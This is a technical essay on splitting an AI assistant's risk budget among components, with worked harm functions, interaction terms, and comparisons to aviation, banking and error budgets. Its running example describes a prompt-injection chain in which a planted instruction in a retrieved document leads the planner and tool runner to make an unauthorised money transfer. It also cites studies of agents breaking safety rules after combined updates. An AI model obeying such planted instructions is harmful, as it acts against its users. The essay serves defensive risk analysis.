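# Dividing a system-wide risk budget among interacting AI components

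## What dividing a risk limit among components involves

A risk budget is the most harm that the people responsible for a system will accept from it over a given period. Organisations often split this total into smaller limits so that each team has its own limit to meet. For example, the International Federation of Airworthiness, a body that promotes aviation safety, starts from the objective that all of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. It then assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each condition may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

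Simple division like this is safe when any single failure is enough to cause the harm and failures are rare and independent. If ten components each fail with probability 0.001, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 0.00996. Adding the ten probabilities gives 0.01, which overstates the risk by a negligible amount.

AI products often break those conditions. An assistant that acts for its users may consist of several *components*, parts that are each owned by one team: a retrieval service that looks up documents, a planning model that chooses actions, and a tool runner that sends emails and transfers money. Some harms occur only when two or three components have faults at once. For example, the retrieval service returns a document containing a planted instruction, the planning model treats it as the user's request, and the tool runner carries it out without asking for confirmation.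 Dividing the total risk limit among the teams is difficult because some of the harm can't be attributed to any one team alone.

### A system with three components

A hypothetical assistant has a retrieval service (A), a planner (B) and a tool runner (C). Its owners measure expected harm in points per month and tolerate up to 60. All the figures are illustrative.

To measure what a component does to the total, the owners need something to put in its place. The *reference version* of a component is a safe or fault-free stand-in for it. The *fault level* places a component on a scale between the two: 1 is today's version, 0 is the reference version, and 0.5 would be a version half as faulty as today's. The *harm function* F then gives the expected harm of the whole system from the three fault levels *a*, *b* and *c*:

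F(*a*, *b*, *c*) = 10*a* + 20*b* + 10*c* + 30*ab* + 0*ac* + 12*bc* + 18*abc*

The first three coefficients are the *stand-alone harms*, meaning the harm that remains when one component is at today's fault level and reference versions replace the other two. The other four are *interaction terms*. Each is the part of the harm that appears only when a particular group of components is faulty together, and it shrinks in proportion when any member of the group improves. We can find each interaction term by subtraction. For example, retrieval and the planner together cause 60 points of harm, and their stand-alone harms are 10 and 20, so their interaction term is 30. The AC term is zero, as expected if retrieved text reaches the tool runner only through the planner and a sound planner passes nothing bad on.

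| Components at today's fault level | New harm that this group brings | Total harm, points a month |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 10 |
| A and B | 30 | 60 |
| A and C | 0 | 20 |
| B and C | 12 | 42 |
| A, B and C | 18 | 100 |

If the planner's team halves its fault level and the other teams change nothing, four terms also halve, and the total falls to 10 + 10 + 10 + 15 + 0 + 6 + 9 = 60.

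### Why separate limits fail

Suppose the owners divide the 60 points equally, giving each component a limit of 20, and each team tests its component alone, with reference versions of the other two. Retrieval scores 10, the planner 20 and the tool runner 10. Every component passes, and the total is 40, so the product appears to be 20 points under budget. In operation, however, it causes 100. The other 60 points are the interaction terms, which no team could have detected by testing its component alone.

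Spera (2026) proved a formal version of this failure in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it once they combine their capabilities. The counterexample uses only two capabilities and one rule, which requires both and produces the forbidden result. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this sort of escalation for decades. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) similarly proves that some pairs of agents are safe on every input separately but unsafe together. These proofs show that testing components separately cannot guarantee a safe system, but they don't show how often safe components become unsafe when combined. Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks in which an agent used several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step needing two or more earlier results at once. That figure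 measures opportunities for interaction, not how often harm occurs.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, tested whether updates that are safe alone can cause harm together. They used an agent whose memory, prompts, skills and tools update themselves with experience, and paired updates to different components. No attacker was involved in any of the updates. They ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone, and with both, and counted only pairs for which the agent was safe and still useful in the first three runs. In their illustration, one update adds a man named Bob to a group of authorised users and the other gives that group access to a bank account; either change is harmless without the other. With both updates active, the agent broke a safety rule in 22 of 157 pairs on one benchmark, 2 of 11 on another and 19 of 1,243 on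 a third.

They then tested triples in all eight configurations listed in the table above. In 15 of 138 triples on one benchmark and 3 of 578 on another, seven configurations were safe and only the full combination failed. Three-way interactions like the 18 points for ABC therefore do occur in tested systems, and a programme that tests every pair can still miss them. The measured rates are a poor guide to other systems, because they range from about 0.5% to 18%, the highest is based on eleven pairs, and all of them come from one 32-billion-parameter model.

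*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that developers should test the whole system, with all its agents assembled as they will run in deployment, rather than its components. This is right, and it gives the total risk, but it does not settle how much of that total each team should answer for. In *CENTRY*, a framework for monitoring AI risk in operation, Banerjee and Raju (2026) write a system's budget as the sum of budgets for its datasets, hardware and models. They acknowledge that interactions add to the risk, but they leave it to the user's chosen rating procedure to include those interactions in the three parts, and choosing that procedure is most of the problem.

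### How faults interact

Faults in the retrieval and planner components are *compounding faults*, meaning that each makes the other more damaging. Separately, they account for 10 and 20 points, which sum to 30, but when they occur together they account for 60.

*Overlapping safeguards* behave differently. Suppose a system faces 100 attacks a month and has two filters, each of which independently stops 90% of the attacks that reach it. One filter alone stops 90 attacks, and the two together stop 99. Removing one filter therefore lets only 9 more attacks through each month, but removing both lets 99 more through. A team that tests removing one safeguard at a time will conclude that it can do without each of them. That may be true of each while the other stays in place, but the team cannot safely remove both.

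The third kind is a *shared cause* that makes components fail together. Two components that each fail once in 100 requests will, if independent, fail together once in 10,000. If a tenth of each one's failures instead come from common events that hit both, the joint probability is 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108, nearly eleven times as high. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta-factor model is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, notes that even a modest common cause can dominate when protective barriers have small independent failure probabilities. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards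 that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together with probability 0.0000000001 if the failures are independent, but with probability 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add no protection.

Where AI components fall between those extremes has to be measured, and the signs are not encouraging. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write the same missile-defence program many times, in three programming languages and with models from several developers. They ran the 48 versions that passed a first screening on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous passages in the specification that all the programs were written from. Redundancy still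 helped, since a single version failed on 387 inputs on average and a majority vote among three versions failed on 131.

Other studies have also found that models' errors are correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, which suggests that improving the models will not remove the problem. On 568 questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. Kim and colleagues found still more agreement between models with the same developer or the same architecture, and two components that run on one base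 model share both.

### The opposite case in finance

Much of the theory of dividing risk comes from finance, where the combined risk is usually smaller than the sum of the separate risks. For example, if two independent losses have standard deviations of 3 and 4 (the standard deviation measures how widely results scatter around their average), their sum has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, not 7, because the bad months of one seldom coincide with the bad months of the other. Denault (2001), in *Coherent allocation of risk capital*, defines the allocation problem as the fair division of this reduction, here 2 units out of 7. In the three-component system, the stand-alone harms total 40 but the system causes 100, so the owners have 60 points of extra harm to divide. A rule that works well for dividing a reduction may not be suitable for dividing this extra harm.

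The two examples also scale differently. Halving both financial positions halves the standard deviation, to 2.5. Halving all three fault levels in the assistant cuts the harm by about two thirds, from 100 to 32.75, because each interaction term multiplies two or three fault levels and so falls to a quarter or an eighth. Euler allocation depends on risk scaling in proportion, as it does in the financial example.

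In finance, however, risks can also combine to produce a loss larger than the sum of the separate losses, and regulators once overlooked this. Banks separately computed the capital they needed against market risk (prices move) and credit risk (borrowers do not pay), then added the two. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2008), in *Regulatory capital for market and credit risk interaction*, showed that this sum, which many people considered cautious, can be too low. In their simplest example, the value of a portfolio is minus the product of a credit factor and a market factor, both of which start at 0.5. If either factor alone moves to 5.5, the portfolio loses 2.5. If both do, it loses 30, which is 25 more than the sum of the separate losses. They proved that the separate losses add up to the true loss in every scenario only if the portfolio splits into a part that depends only on credit factors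 and a part that depends only on market factors.

Their realistic case was lending in Swiss francs to borrowers who earn in another currency. When the franc rises, the debt grows and becomes harder for the borrower to repay. For borrowers with a weak credit rating, the combined risk in their simulation was 1.43 to 7.59 times the sum of the separate figures. The Basel Committee's *Findings on the interaction of market and credit risk* (2009) notes that the financial crisis illustrated how the two risks can reinforce each other. In *Towards the integrated measurement and management of market and credit risk*, Hartmann, Kwast and Praet (2009) compared the franc loans with a study of British data in which adding interest-rate risk to credit risk overstated the total, and they concluded that the direction depends on the case. The same holds for AI components, so a product's owners need to find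 out whether the interaction raises or lowers the total risk before they borrow a rule.

### Shares, charges and limits

"Dividing the risk" can mean any of three tasks, which are easy to confuse because each produces a list with one number per team.

A *share* is the part of a system's current risk that an analyst attributes to a component. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits the total risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks among risk factors and finds that none of the four main factors clearly drives it. No one has to pay or keep risk below a limit because of this split.

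A *charge* is the money, engineering time or release delay that a team bears for its component's risk. It is meant to change what the team does next, so it should fall when the component improves. The planner's team can take 40 points off the total by halving the planner's fault level. If doing so barely changes the team's charge, the charge has failed, even if the share it was based on looked fair.

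One list of component shares may not serve two purposes, even for a single figure on a single day. In *RiskTrace*, Sui and Tang (2026) separate five questions that bankers ask about the same capital requirement, including how much deleting a position would save and how to split the reported figure into parts that add up to it. In their smallest example, capital equals the larger of two positions, both of size 1. Deleting either position saves nothing, but the split must still allocate one unit. Rules for AI components differ in the same way. A component's with-and-without contribution is today's total minus the total with that component at its reference version. In the three-component system, these contributions sum to 178 points, while the shares given by the Shapley value, which averages each component's contribution over every order in which the components could be added, sum to exactly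 100.

A *limit* is the most risk that a component may contribute, and it applies to future versions as well as the current one. The limits must keep the assistant's total to 60 points, but they don't have to explain how today's 100 arose. The shares of today's risk don't determine the limits, because more than one change would bring the total to 60. Halving the planner's fault level would do it, and so would replacing the tool runner with the reference version. The better choice depends on what each change would cost, which the shares don't measure. Aviation's limit of one in a billion hours was likewise derived from a tolerated total and a count of failure conditions, without attributing past accidents to particular conditions.

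## Setting the total and listing the components

Before dividing a risk limit, a product's owners have to state it precisely enough to measure whether they have kept to it. A limit of "60 points a month" doesn't specify which harms count, how bad one is compared with another, whether the figure should grow with the number of users, or whether it applies to an average month or to the worst ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that safety standards place such decisions at the start of the process, along with defining the system's boundaries and likely users.

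### What the total must specify

The assistant's points need a definition. If one point means a hundred dollars lost, a leaked medical record has no obvious value in points, so someone has to choose one. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, puts numbers only on harms with a measurable unit, such as money or hours of outage. It leaves other harms, such as damage to someone's dignity, out of the sum and assesses them separately, and it allows no business benefit to offset a prohibited outcome. This avoids arbitrary exchange rates between harms, but the owners then have to stay within several limits instead of one.

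They must also choose an *exposure unit*, the unit they count harm against, such as a task, a session or an hour of use. MathPages, a website on mathematics, compares two aircraft systems that each just meet a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours when every flight lasts 10 hours. On an aircraft that makes 2-hour flights, the first system still meets the limit, because its chance of failing on a flight is proportional to the time in the air. If the second system's chance of failing is the same on every flight, however short, its rate rises to five per billion hours.

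An AI agent that loads a corrupted memory file at the start of each session would behave like the second system. Its harm per session stays constant, but its harm per task rises as sessions get shorter. Total harm also rises with use. If the assistant causes 60 points of harm over 10,000 tasks a month, it causes 0.006 points per task. If use doubles, harm per task stays the same but the monthly total rises to 120 points, even though no component has become worse. A limit per task is useful for comparing versions, but only a monthly limit restrains the total harm people suffer.

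The period and the choice of statistic can matter even more. Suppose repairs bring the assistant's average harm down to exactly 60 points a month, all of it from a 1% chance each month of a fraud that causes 6,000 points of harm. The table applies four possible limits to this system.

| What the limit bounds | Limit | The assistant's figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm in a month | 60 points | 60 points | pass |
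| Chance of an incident above 1,000 points in a month | 2% | 1% | pass |
| Chance of such an incident in a year | 2% | 11.4% | fail |
| Average harm in the worst 5% of months | 600 points | 1,200 points | fail |

Averages are the easiest of these to divide. As Srivastava notes, expected losses from different causes add up whether or not the causes are independent, provided no loss is counted twice. Probabilities and worst-case figures generally don't. The harm function F uses averages for this reason, so its seven terms can be summed. But an average doesn't show the 6,000-point fraud, so the owners need a second check. Srivastava's method requires at least one *stress scenario* for any system with authority to act at scale. This is a severe but plausible case, such as a shared component failing everywhere at once. The owners ask whether they and the system could withstand it. They rarely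 know the scenario's probability, but they don't need it for this check.

### What AI developers state

In December 2025, none of the twelve AI companies with published safety frameworks had stated a total in this sense. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks on criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored highest, at 22%, on defining a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept. OpenAI scored 16%, xAI scored 13%, and the other nine scored below 10%.

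Some companies described the harm. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither stated what probability of such an event it would accept. A company that tolerates one chance in ten a year and a company that tolerates one in a million could both adopt OpenAI's definition, so the definition can't serve as a limit on risk. However, the scores measure only what each company commits to in its documents, and a company may work with internal figures it doesn't publish.

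For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated fuller frameworks, but thresholds were still "rarely quantitative". The best framework grade was a B−, for Anthropic. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause development, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. A company cannot divide a limit of that kind among components in advance, because the limit's size depends on how careful a competitor turns out to be.

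Anthropic's policy has changed the most visibly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version set out levels of capability and the safeguards needed at each to keep catastrophic risk "acceptable", and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), came out too late for the index. It has a long section on risk reports and their external review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Outsiders may well learn more about current risk from these reports, but estimating that risk doesn't set a limit on it.

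The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, doesn't require a numerical risk total. Ziosi and colleagues report that signatories may express risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or in numbers. One of the Code's examples is a score of "moderate", which can't be divided among teams. Another pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, and would be close to a usable total if it also specified a period and an exposure unit. The Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, which company frameworks often leave out. Ziosi and colleagues also found that developers tend to judge each risk separately and seldom say how they would combine the risks.

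### Whether to use a number at all

Most developers use *capability thresholds*, which describe what a model can do, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare these with *risk thresholds*, which state how likely and how severe a harm may be. Capability is only a stand-in for harm, so a capability threshold can restrict a harmless model or permit a dangerous one. A risk threshold applies to the harm directly. It can also use the same unit for different dangers, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on one while neglecting another of equal size, and it leaves engineers free to find the cheapest safeguard that works. (Koessler and colleagues concede that good estimates could guide spending even without a threshold.)

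Their main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of frontier AI reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. A general-purpose model also has so many uses that its developer can't foresee them all or fairly be held responsible for them all. Someone also has to decide how much harm is acceptable, which means putting a value on lives and on future generations. I don't think this last point counts against using numbers in particular, since a company that releases a model has made the same decision without writing it down.

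The effect on honesty is harder to judge. A company that fixes its limit before it sees the results can't decide afterwards that whatever it measured is acceptable. But it also commits itself to acting on the estimate, which gives it a reason to keep the estimate low. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and asking different people to estimate different steps on the way to a harm, so that no single person can steer the result. Dividing the total makes the problem worse because every team with a limit gains the same reason to underestimate its risk.

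Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions about frontier models, mainly by helping companies set capability thresholds, but shouldn't determine those decisions until risk estimates improve. This is hard to dispute for the rarest catastrophes. Srivastava calculates that showing a failure rate is below one in a thousand, with 95% confidence, takes 2,995 independent trials without a failure. By the same formula, a rate below one in a billion would take about 3 billion. Risk is easier to estimate for an assistant that sends emails and moves money, because many of its harms are common enough to count. The assistant's owners also have less choice about using a numerical limit, because they need one to divide among three teams.

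They can still avoid treating the number as more exact than it is by setting two thresholds. According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries require operators whose risk falls between two such thresholds to keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

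### How aviation reached one in a billion

Aviation's limit of one in a billion began with a rough estimate. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, British officials who certified Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that aircraft systems caused about 10% of these, which gave a total of one per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness instead reports that systems caused four accidents per 10 million hours and that the target of one was an improvement. In both accounts, the total came from the accident record, adjusted by judgement, rather than from a theory of what risk passengers should accept.

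To check a design against that total, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results, which the officials found impractical. They instead assumed that an aircraft had 100 catastrophic failure conditions and split the total equally among them. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions and each just met its limit, the total would be three times what the officials intended, and checking the conditions one at a time would not reveal this. The FAA keeps the figure because decades of service have shown that the resulting level of safety is acceptable, but AI products have no such record.

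This scheme sets limits for failure conditions rather than components. Engineers define a failure condition by its effect on the aircraft. Regulators also forbid designs in which a single failure can be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is, so a catastrophic condition normally takes several failures at once. Interactions therefore have their own limits. The equivalent for the assistant would be a limit on the event "a planted instruction leads to an unauthorised transfer", which takes faults in all three components. That limit covers the interaction, but it doesn't specify which of the three teams must act when the event happens too often.

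The permitted rate also depends on severity. Minor failure conditions may occur up to about once in 1,000 flight hours, major ones once in 100,000, hazardous ones once in 10 million and catastrophic ones once in a billion. The FAA warns that meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates the failure can happen. Before engineers treat two failures as independent, they must also look for anything that could cause both, such as a design error, a maintenance mistake or a fire in the same part of the aircraft.

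Researchers have begun to propose similar schemes for AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) divides a total limit for an automatic braking system among its failure modes and weights each by exposure. If fog covers a tenth of driving hours, a failure that occurs only in fog can have a limit ten times as high as one that can occur at any time, and still use the same amount of the budget. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) considers an equal split over an agent's steps. This gives the best guaranteed result under the paper's assumptions, though an unequal split may work better in practice when some steps are harder than others.

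### Error budgets

Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, set an *error budget*, the amount of failure a service is allowed in a given period, and divide it among services that depend on one another. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a Google-style service that must be available 99.99% of the time, which allows 53 minutes of outage a year. It relies on five other services, each available 99.999% of the time, and fails if any of them fails. Those five can use up 26 minutes between them, which leaves 27 for the service's own faults. Its team expects one complete outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of the service. These equal 1.6 complete outages, so the team has about 17 minutes to detect and repair each of the four.

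If several parts of a product rely on the same service, Treynor and colleagues count that service only once, because a single failure of it brings the product down no matter how many parts rely on it. The calculation depends on this property, which the assistant's interaction terms lack.

The rules for an overspent budget carry over better. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) requires a team to halt all releases except the most urgent fixes and security patches if its service has used up its budget over the past four weeks. The team must also work on reliability if its own bug was the cause. It may continue with other work if the cause was a company-wide network problem or a service run by another team that has frozen its own releases. But it must work on reliability after all if a review finds that it could have made its service less dependent on the part that failed. Under that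 rule, the planner's team couldn't blame retrieval for every planted instruction if the planner could have learned to ignore them. The policy sends disputes to the chief technology officer.

### Listing components and their owners

A practical way to build the list is to follow a user's request through to its final effect and write down everything that could change the outcome. Srivastava includes the model, prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources, memory and safeguards, and warns about the monitor "that nobody owns". Each entry needs one team that can change it and a reference version that can replace it in a test. If two teams can change the same entry, the owners should divide it or make one team answerable, though under some rules splitting a component also changes the other teams' shares. An entry that nobody can change should not have a limit, because nobody could act on the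 limit.

A base model that several components share is the most awkward case. Suppose retrieval and the planner both run on one, and a new version of it halves both fault levels. The assistant's harm falls from 100 points to 43, a saving of 57. Halving only retrieval's fault level would have saved 29 points, and halving only the planner's would have saved 40. If the owners credit each team with its own figure, they give the two teams 69 points of credit for a 57-point saving that neither team worked on.

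It is better to list the base model once, as a separate component owned by the team that selects and upgrades it. That team usually can't retrain the model, but it can change supplier, delay an upgrade or demand more tests. No fault-free model exists to serve as the reference version, but a stronger model or human answers on a sample of tasks could stand in for one, and the owners should record which they used. If they don't list the model separately, as in the three-component example, its faults count towards the fault levels of the components that use it.

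Nobody within the company owns outside data, but somebody decides which sources to admit and how to filter them. For the assistant, the retrieval team makes these decisions, so its fault level should reflect how the service performs on a stated mix of documents, including hostile ones. Treynor and colleagues likewise advise engineers to identify any outside code, services and data they rely on, and to treat the owners of shared infrastructure as participants in the design.

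Users belong in the operating conditions, not on the list of components. The total should come with the assumed mix of users and number of attacks. Thurgood's policy exempts a team when users outside the service's intended scope, such as security testers, consumed the budget. Exempting all misuse of an AI assistant would go too far, because the assistant must resist misuse. The assumed number of attacks needs regular review because, as Srivastava notes, attackers respond to the system and its safeguards. An estimate therefore holds only for the version tested and the level of effort the testers tried.

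### Holding back a reserve

Even with a good list, some faults will combine in ways that nobody has tested. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that keeping the parts of a system within their budgets guarantees the total only if there is room in the total for risk that the division left out. The owners should therefore set aside part of the total as a *reserve* and divide only the rest.

Suppose the assistant's owners have tested every pair of components but never all three together, and the planner's team then halves its fault level. The owners calculate a total of 51 points from the pair results and believe they have 9 to spare. The true total is 60, because the untested three-way term adds 9. If they had given those 9 points to the teams, the assistant would have gone over its limit even though every component was in compliance.

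The size of the reserve is a judgement, but it should at least cover the largest interaction that the tests could plausibly have missed. The EU Code's safety margin is a useful checklist. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the margin allows for changes in the system after its assessment, weaknesses in the assessment and safeguards that people get round. A reserve can't replace joint testing, because without joint testing the owners would have to hold back their whole budget to cover the system's current interactions.

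A reserve leaves the teams with tighter limits, which take more work to meet. The owners can release some of it as joint tests rule out interactions. Until then, whoever is responsible for the total should control the reserve, because a team that can draw on it will probably use it to cover its own known faults, leaving nothing for unknown interactions.

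## Measuring the harm that components cause together

The owners of a product can find its interaction terms only by experiment. They replace some components with reference versions, run the whole system, record the harm, and repeat with a different group. They then compare the totals to find how much harm each group adds.

### The replacement experiment

For the assistant, the owners first need reference versions of three components. Documents that staff have checked by hand could replace retrieval, plans written by people could replace the planner, and a tool runner with fixed, fully tested rules could replace the current one. Everything else has to stay the same in every run, including the mix of tasks, the number of attacks and how the owners score harm. Srivastava likewise says that comparing runs with and without a safeguard shows its effect only if nothing else differs.

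The owners run all eight configurations and obtain the totals in the earlier table, which range from 0 when every component is replaced to 100 when none is. To get a group's interaction term, they take the group's total and subtract the terms of every smaller group inside it.

| Group | Calculation | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 − 10 − 20 | 30 |
| A and C | 20 − 10 − 10 | 0 |
| B and C | 42 − 20 − 10 | 12 |
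| A, B and C | 100 − 10 − 20 − 10 − 30 − 0 − 12 | 18 |

If a system still causes harm with every component replaced, no team is responsible for that harm, and the owners should subtract it from every total before dividing the rest among the teams.

Testers can also run the experiment in the opposite direction, starting with a fault-free system and adding faults. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, did this with agents that act on guesses about their teammates. They replayed the same episodes with one or two chosen guesses made wrong and recorded how much worse the team did. This method works before anyone has deployed the faulty component. However, it assumes that real errors are no more likely in the situations where they do the most damage, and attackers look for those situations.

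Logs of the running system are no substitute for replacing components. Some AI systems learn which model or tool to send each task to, and *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (Armstrong, 2026) shows how to turn these learned preferences into additive shares. Armstrong states that the shares describe the system's preferences and may not match the effect of removing a component.

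At this scale, another language model will often score the harm. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company. If the judge runs on the planner's base model, it is likely to miss some of the planner's faults, so the owners should check a sample of its scores by hand.

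The eight totals determine F only where every fault level is 0 or 1. Using F between those values means assuming that harm changes in proportion to each level. This assumption is exactly right if "half as faulty" means that the system uses today's planner on a random half of its tasks and the reference planner on the rest, and tasks don't affect one another. Real repairs aren't random, though, and a team may fix the faults that attackers exploit most or the ones that never mattered. When the planner's team releases a version that it believes is half as faulty, the owners should run the whole system again and check whether the total is near the 60 points that F gives.

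### Choosing the reference version

The choice of reference version can even change the sign of a result. Suppose the assistant can't act without a planner and so causes no harm, and that last year's planner was worse than today's, with a fault level of 1.25.

| What replaces today's planner | Total harm | Reduction from 100 | What the reduction measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | the harm of having a planner at all |
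| A fault-free planner | 20 | 80 | the harm that depends on the planner's faults |
| Last year's planner | 120 | −20 | the effect of this year's changes |

All three figures are correct, but they suit different decisions. Switching the planner off is the right test if the owners are considering withdrawing the feature, though they would also have to count the lost benefits. Comparing the planner with last year's version shows whether a new release has made things worse. To divide the budget, the owners need to compare it with a fault-free planner, since faults are what the planner's team can remove. Last year's version is a poor baseline for this because a team with a terrible old version would appear to be preventing harm.

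Switching a component off also changes how the other components behave. Without retrieval, the planner may answer from memory and invent facts, so the measured change mixes the harm retrieval was causing with new harm from its absence.

Published experiments on AI agents mostly measure how useful components are, and they compare the components against different things. *AgentSHAP* (2025) removes tools from an agent and measures how much the agent's answer changes. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) instead replaces an agent's default modules, such as planning and reflection, with test variants in every combination. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tests all 32 combinations of five parts of an agent, each switched on or off. On a question-answering benchmark, adding the planning instructions lowered the score on average. The experiment compared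 these instructions only with having none, so it doesn't show whether better ones would have helped.

A reference version can have faults too, and these reduce the harm that the experiment detects. If the supposedly fault-free planner has a fault level of 0.1, the total harm with it in place is 28 points rather than 20, and the planner being tested appears to account for 72 points instead of 80. The owners should therefore record which reference they used and keep using the same one for as long as they want to compare results.

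### Extreme events in simulated systems

The fullest use of this procedure on a risk measure is in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), which studied groups of language-model agents in a simulated economy, stock market and social network. The study counted an event as extreme when a measure of risk, such as the volatility of inflation or of share prices, passed a threshold set by experts. It then examined how much each action by each agent had contributed.

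Experts chose a safe action for each simulation to serve as the reference. In the economy, the agent works and spends 80% of what it could. In the stock market it holds its shares, and in the social network it does nothing. For any group of actions, the researchers forced the agents to repeat those actions, substituted the safe action everywhere else, and reran the simulation from the start. They measured risk relative to a run with only safe actions.

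They tested their method on a small case with 4 agents and 5 time steps, which makes 20 actions and 2²⁰, or about a million, possible groups. They estimated the shares by restoring the original actions one at a time, in a random sample of orders, and recording how the risk changed at each step. They then compared these estimates with the exact shares. The table gives the range across five language models and two of the simulations. A similarity of 1 means the estimated shares have exactly the right proportions.

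| Orders sampled | Similarity to the exact shares |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.663 to 0.976 |
| 100 | 0.950 to 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 0.991 to 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 to 1.000 |

A thousand orders need 20,000 simulations, about a fiftieth of the full million. A similarity of 0.99 still allows a combined error about 14% as large as the shares themselves, and most of that error could fall on a few small shares. Tang and colleagues also used 1,000 orders in their main experiments, where 10 or 20 agents took several hundred actions in total. Nobody can calculate the exact shares at that size, so the accuracy of those estimates is unknown.

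The actions with the largest shares were replaced with safe ones to check whether they mattered. In the stock market, replacing the top ten cut the risk by 51% to 78%, depending on the model. In the economy, replacement worked less reliably, and with the model Qwen-Plus, replacing the top three raised the risk by 32%. A share averages an action's effect over many combinations, so it doesn't always predict what one particular replacement will do.

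This is good evidence that the calculation works when a system can be rerun at will. It is harder to do for deployed systems such as the assistant, because its owners can't rerun past interactions with customers. They would need a test copy with realistic users, documents and attackers, and every total would leave out any harm that the copy failed to reproduce. The study also explains particular past events, whereas a budget concerns average harm over all the events that might happen.

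Forcing agents to repeat their actions can also hide a component's contribution to the harm. Suppose the retrieval service returned a planted instruction and the planner obeyed it by ordering a transfer. If testers substitute a clean document but force the planner to order the transfer anyway, the harm remains and the document appears not to have mattered. A planner running freely would have read the clean document and ordered nothing. To measure components rather than single actions, testers must let the components they haven't replaced respond to the new situation.

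### What the experiment costs

With *n* components there are 2ⁿ configurations: 8 for three components, 32 for five, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. When a harm is rare, each configuration also needs many runs for the harm to show up.

If a harm occurs with probability *p* in each of *N* independent runs, the standard error of the measured rate, as a fraction of the rate itself, is √((1 − *p*)/(*pN*)). For rare harms this is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of harmful runs, so a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 harmful runs. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the owners need about 10 million runs. Measuring all eight configurations would take about 80 million runs if their rates are similar, which would cost $800,000 at one cent a run. Measuring the average harm per run takes more runs if harms vary in size. If the standard deviation of their sizes is three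 times the average size, the same precision takes ten times as many runs.

Showing that a failure rate is below some limit takes fewer runs than measuring the rate. By Srivastava's formula, about 300,000 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. But if even one run fails, the test no longer shows this, and a system with a failure rate one third of the limit has only a 37% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a failure.

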